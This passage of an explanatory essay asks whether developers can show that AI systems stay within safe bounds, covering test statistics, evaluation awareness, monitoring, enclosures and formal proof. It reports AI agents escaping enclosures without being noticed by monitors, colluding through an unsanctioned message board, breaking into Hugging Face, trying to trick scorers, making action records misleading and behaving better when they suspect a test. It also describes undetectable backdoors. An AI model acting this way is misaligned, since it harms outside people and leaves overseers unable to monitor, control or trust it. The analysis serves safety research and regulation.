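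A single failure would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million, but a developer that had planned for one failure could get back below one in a million with about 4.7 million trials. A developer can't keep testing until it gets a passing result, though, because that makes a lucky pass more likely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a limit that stays valid whenever the testers stop, and applies it to the combined probability of every kind of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed, which is what a regulator would most like to know. But the limit only covers use that resembles the test sessions.

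Common safety tests use far fewer than three million trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 prompts. Even 520 harmless answers in a row show only that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%.

A low failure rate can also mean many failures if enough people use the product. An assistant that handles ten million tasks a day and fails once in a million will fail ten times a day. If the public will use a product *N* times in total, testers can show that they expect less than one failure only by demonstrating a rate below 1/*N*. That takes 3*N* trials without a failure, so they would have to test the product three times as much as the public will ever use it. Testing alone therefore can't show that a popular assistant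 will avoid a harm that must never happen.

Developers' published failure rates of zero are often hard to use in the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, and Anthropic's counted tasks that the model had tried up to 30 times each, so neither result can be treated as *n* independent trials. If a developer reports 0% without giving the number of trials, a few failures may have been rounded down to zero.

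A model's measured failure rate can depend heavily on which trials are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the first three among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, or one in 47,000. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four cases in all, or one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because it includes many runs in which Claude had no opportunity to do this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in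 nine of 43 runs.

Testers can find rare failures faster by concentrating on the situations most likely to cause them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reported that this took 198 times fewer samples than random testing in one experiment and 3,100 times fewer in another. The method is a good way to show that a system is unsafe. But if it finds no failures, the developer can't use 3/*n* to bound the failure rate, because the testers didn't choose their trials at random.

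Testing works well for AlphaFold because its inputs are all of one type and researchers can compare its predictions with structures that laboratories have measured. It gets shapes wrong far more often than once in a million predictions, but the test under a bounded-operation rule is whether it does anything other than predict shapes.

### When the model suspects a test

The formula assumes that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. AlphaFold can't tell a test from real use, but a general model often can. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December 2026 findings, says that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

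In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, so the only evidence about real use comes from the 4% of trials in which it suspects nothing. Only 120,000 of three million clean trials would then count. The upper limit on the failure rate would be one in 40,000, and the developer would need 75 million clean trials to restore a limit of one in a million. Even these figures assume that the model writes down every suspicion. If it can suspect a test without mentioning it, nobody knows how many trials count.

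A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Anthropic comes closer to measuring whether it does by using tools that read the model's internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a judge model found test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

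One small experiment suggests that telling a model its behaviour is being measured can change that behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The newer model behaved better in both conditions, but its test results are a worse guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

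Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked real people, and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So testers can't correct for suspicion by assuming that real behaviour is always a bit worse than test behaviour. They would have to measure the effect for each model and kind of task, or run tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

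### Showing that a model lacks an ability

A developer could avoid the question of how a model chooses to behave by showing that the model can't cause the harm. This is the inability argument, the simplest of the four kinds of argument in *Safety Cases*.

Letting a model try to build a biological weapon would be a dangerous way to test whether it can, so testers choose a safer proxy task that any model able to cause the harm could also do, and show that the model fails at it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes this method for hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could cause serious damage, derives proxy tasks from each, and uses the test results to support the claim that the risk is acceptable.

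The argument fails if any of its steps fails. The testers may have overlooked a way of causing harm, or the model may have an ability that their prompts didn't bring out. To guard against hidden abilities, testers train the model on examples of people doing the task and see whether it improves. An advanced model might resist even this training. Users may also get more out of the model later by connecting it to better software. *Safety Cases* therefore recommends a large margin, meaning that the model also fails at much easier versions of the task. GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that struggled to write a coherent page, has such a margin for almost any catastrophe.

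*Safety Cases* rates this kind of evidence as strong but says it scales weakly. The authors expected that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running. Because the skills overlap, a developer can't keep adding useful abilities without bringing the system closer to dangerous ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by 2025 several developers had reported either that new models had set off early-warning alerts or that they couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could not plausibly argue that they were incapable of hacking.

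A developer can still show that a general model lacks a particular ability. If a developer kept all advanced biology out of the training data and experts failed to teach it back, the developer might have a convincing inability argument for biological weapons, however good the model was at mathematics. Mateusz's Bounded AI depends on separating abilities in this way. AlphaFold's developer could make an inability argument easily, but the argument fails as badly for a narrow system built for a dangerous task, such as designing viruses, as it does for a general one.

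### Safeguards and trust

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to show either that safeguards will stop the model or that it won't use the ability. In 2024, *Safety Cases* described monitoring and a design that makes models reason in human-readable words as two of the most promising arguments for powerful systems, but AISI's December results weaken both.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning gets less information when the model can solve a problem without writing out its steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra did this with competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that take about six minutes.

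AISI also had models try to escape simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45), which is about 160,000 times the rate of one in a million. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The result shows the risk of relying on limited monitoring and weak enclosures, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would escape in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster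 than they had expected.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that the argument from safeguards will eventually fail for the same reason as the argument from inability. Testers have to play the attacker to show that a safeguard holds, and they can't credibly stand in for a system that is better at attacking than they are. The developer would then have to argue that the model is trustworthy. But evidence of trustworthiness comes mostly from watching the model behave well, so a model's suspicion that it is being tested does the most damage when the developer has no other argument to rely on.

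Companies already combine these arguments. As part of its main argument, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", and that Anthropic would probably catch or limit much of the harm from misalignment it didn't know about. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This is recognisably a safety case, but a regulator applying Aguirre's standard would ask what number "very unlikely" stood for and how Anthropic had arrived at it.

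### The July 2026 break-in

An enclosure, which is supposed to work regardless of the model's goals, is the natural way to demonstrate resource bounds. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that these bounds hold only if the agent can't defeat whatever enforces them.

OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit flaws in software. It had reduced their safeguards but meant to keep them off the internet and, in most of its training and tests, to have them work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents used weaknesses in shared research systems to get around both limits. They first improvised a message to one another on 12 May and first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't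 grasp its significance. They rebuilt the affected system, and within days the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

In August, outside investigators invited by OpenAI published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents in separate enclosures had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. According to Greenblatt, their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check that worried them.

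The investigators looked at the agents' behaviour and reasoning over about a week. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its proposed fixes, so the account of how the enclosure failed comes mostly from the company. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't learn its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach.

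The case weakens statistical evidence as well as confidence in enclosures. Three million trials give a reliable limit only if the trials are independent, and here one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others. If developers tested agents in isolation, escapes could appear extremely rare, and the developers could badly underestimate what would happen once one agent succeeded. In more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had also made the record of an action misleading. The examples they saw were simple trials that a reader would easily notice, and they found no case in which agents altered the original transcripts afterwards. Still, a developer that relied on such records in a safety case would have to show that its agents couldn't corrupt them.

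A limit on computation might have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI had given some agents far more room to reason than its public products allow, and it found that these agents caused most of the incident. They also concentrated on the hardest problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that had to stop after a modest amount of reasoning would have had less chance to look for a way out. Unlike a limit on network access, a limit on computation can be built into hardware that the agent never touches.

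The break-in doesn't show that every enclosure will fail. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest tests after its own incident with Mythos 5, tightened internet access and began to monitor runs in real time, and by October it could resume most of its work. A developer could go further and run a model on computers with no outside connection. AlphaFold works well this way, but a general assistant that has to read email and book flights needs openings in its enclosure, and the developer has to demonstrate that each one is safe.

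### Mathematical proof

A proof would cover every case at once, including those nobody thought to test. The most developed plan for this is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by the mathematician David Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Russell. It has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states precisely which effects are acceptable;
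- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the world model contains the equations for how power flows and the range of demand that engineers consider possible. The specification is that no line may carry more than its rated load. The verifier has to prove that the controller never overloads a line for any demand within that range. If engineers can't rule out an overload, they can put probabilities in the world model and prove that the risk stays below a given number, which would meet Aguirre's requirement.

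The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set out to develop this approach in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In 2024 it planned to use advanced AI to help write the models and proofs, and to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within proven limits. It intended to demonstrate the approach in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. Success would therefore show that developers can bound a capable system in a well-understood job, but it would not directly show that they can bound an assistant that takes on any job a user gives it.

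Engineers have already proved useful properties of very small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied prototype networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. They proved, for example, that certain networks would never report that all was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also showed that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Leading general models are far larger, with billions of adjustable numbers or more.

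The larger difficulty is specifying what to prove. The world model for the aircraft must include positions and speeds, but a model for "this agent will not help anyone make a nerve agent" must include chemistry, the many ways of disguising a question, and what the person asking already knows. A developer could prove something about a simplified version of that world, but the guarantee would be only as good as the simplification.

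Machine-checked mathematics made the third part, the verifier, far more promising in 2026. After Claude helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a computer could check line by line, it was no longer plausible that finding long formal proofs would remain the main obstacle. Proving that seL4, a small operating-system core, meets its specification took researchers about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. If AI can do such work cheaply, developers could verify the software that isolates an agent, limits its spending or keeps its records. They could then demonstrate several resource bounds much better than OpenAI could in July 2026, although a proof about software wouldn't protect them from faulty hardware or incorrect wiring.

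Better theorem provers help much less with task bounds, because there is no agreed formal statement of "does no serious harm" for a machine to prove. Also, the claim "This chatbot never gives dangerous instructions, whatever anyone types" is probably false of every capable chatbot on the market, and no theorem prover can prove a false statement. Better provers may help developers build new systems with provable limits, but they can't add those limits to existing systems that lack them.

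### Whether proof is impossible

Some researchers argue that no amount of progress will let anyone demonstrate the bounds of a general model. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021) makes a well-known version of this argument. Suppose a procedure could tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people. For any program *P*, someone could write a new program that runs *P* and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if *P* finishes, so the procedure could be used to tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the harm-detecting procedure can't exist either.

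The reasoning is sound, but a bounded-operation rule doesn't need such a procedure. A regulator only has to judge particular systems, and can refuse any system whose safety the developer hasn't shown. This is consistent with the theorem, as long as the regulator accepts that it will sometimes refuse safe systems. Developers can also choose designs that are easy to analyse. For example, a program with a timer that cuts it off after an hour will clearly stop, even though no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will.

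Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people can't predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. But claiming that a system will stay within certain bounds is much weaker than predicting exactly what it will do. Strong chess programs are unpredictable in Yampolskiy's sense, yet the rules of chess confine them to playing chess. Whether anything confines a general agent in the same way is an open question.

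A more serious result for regulators comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, shows that a dishonest developer can hide a trigger in a model so that no practical amount of outside testing will find it, provided that standard digital signatures are secure. A regulator that sees only the finished model's answers therefore can't rule out deliberate sabotage, even if the model passes every test. The result gives no reason to think that ordinary training creates such triggers by accident. A regulator could respond by inspecting the training.

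None of these arguments shows that a bounded-operation rule must be a permanent ban. But nobody could comply with a law requiring a method that works for every possible system.

### What would count as a pass

The developer of a narrow system like AlphaFold could already pass a bounded-operation rule by arguing from the program's fixed inputs and outputs, running it without a network connection, and explaining why wrong coordinates can't cause the harms on the regulator's list. The developer wouldn't have to explain how the neural network works, because the proof is about the simple software around it.

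To show that a general agent stays within its bounds, a developer would need to combine several arguments. Suppose a regulator requires that the agent break into outside computers in no more than one in a million tasks. The developer might show that the agent tries this in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, and that the enclosure and monitor miss fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. Multiplied together, these rates meet the limit, and each can be shown with only about 3,000 failure-free trials, instead of the three million needed to test the limit directly. This works only if the agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, and if its attempts in real use are no harder to catch than those in the trials. No developer of a frontier agent can yet take either condition for granted.

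Developers could provide evidence for the first condition by running peralice's experiment on a much larger scale, with realistic tasks and several ways of hinting to the model that it is being tested. A model would pass if its rate of bad behaviour was low and didn't change with the hint. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed but was high, and Fable 5.2's was lower but changed a lot. For the second condition, the attackers who test the enclosure would have to be at least as skilled as the agent, and would probably need help from other AI systems.

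Some general models might pass sooner if the list of harms were shorter or the limit higher. A question-answering model with no network access and a good case that it cannot help make biological weapons could plausibly satisfy a regulator that asked about little else. An agent with GPT-6 Astra's abilities, its user's passwords and access to the open internet could not meet a limit of one in a million on the evidence available in December 2026.
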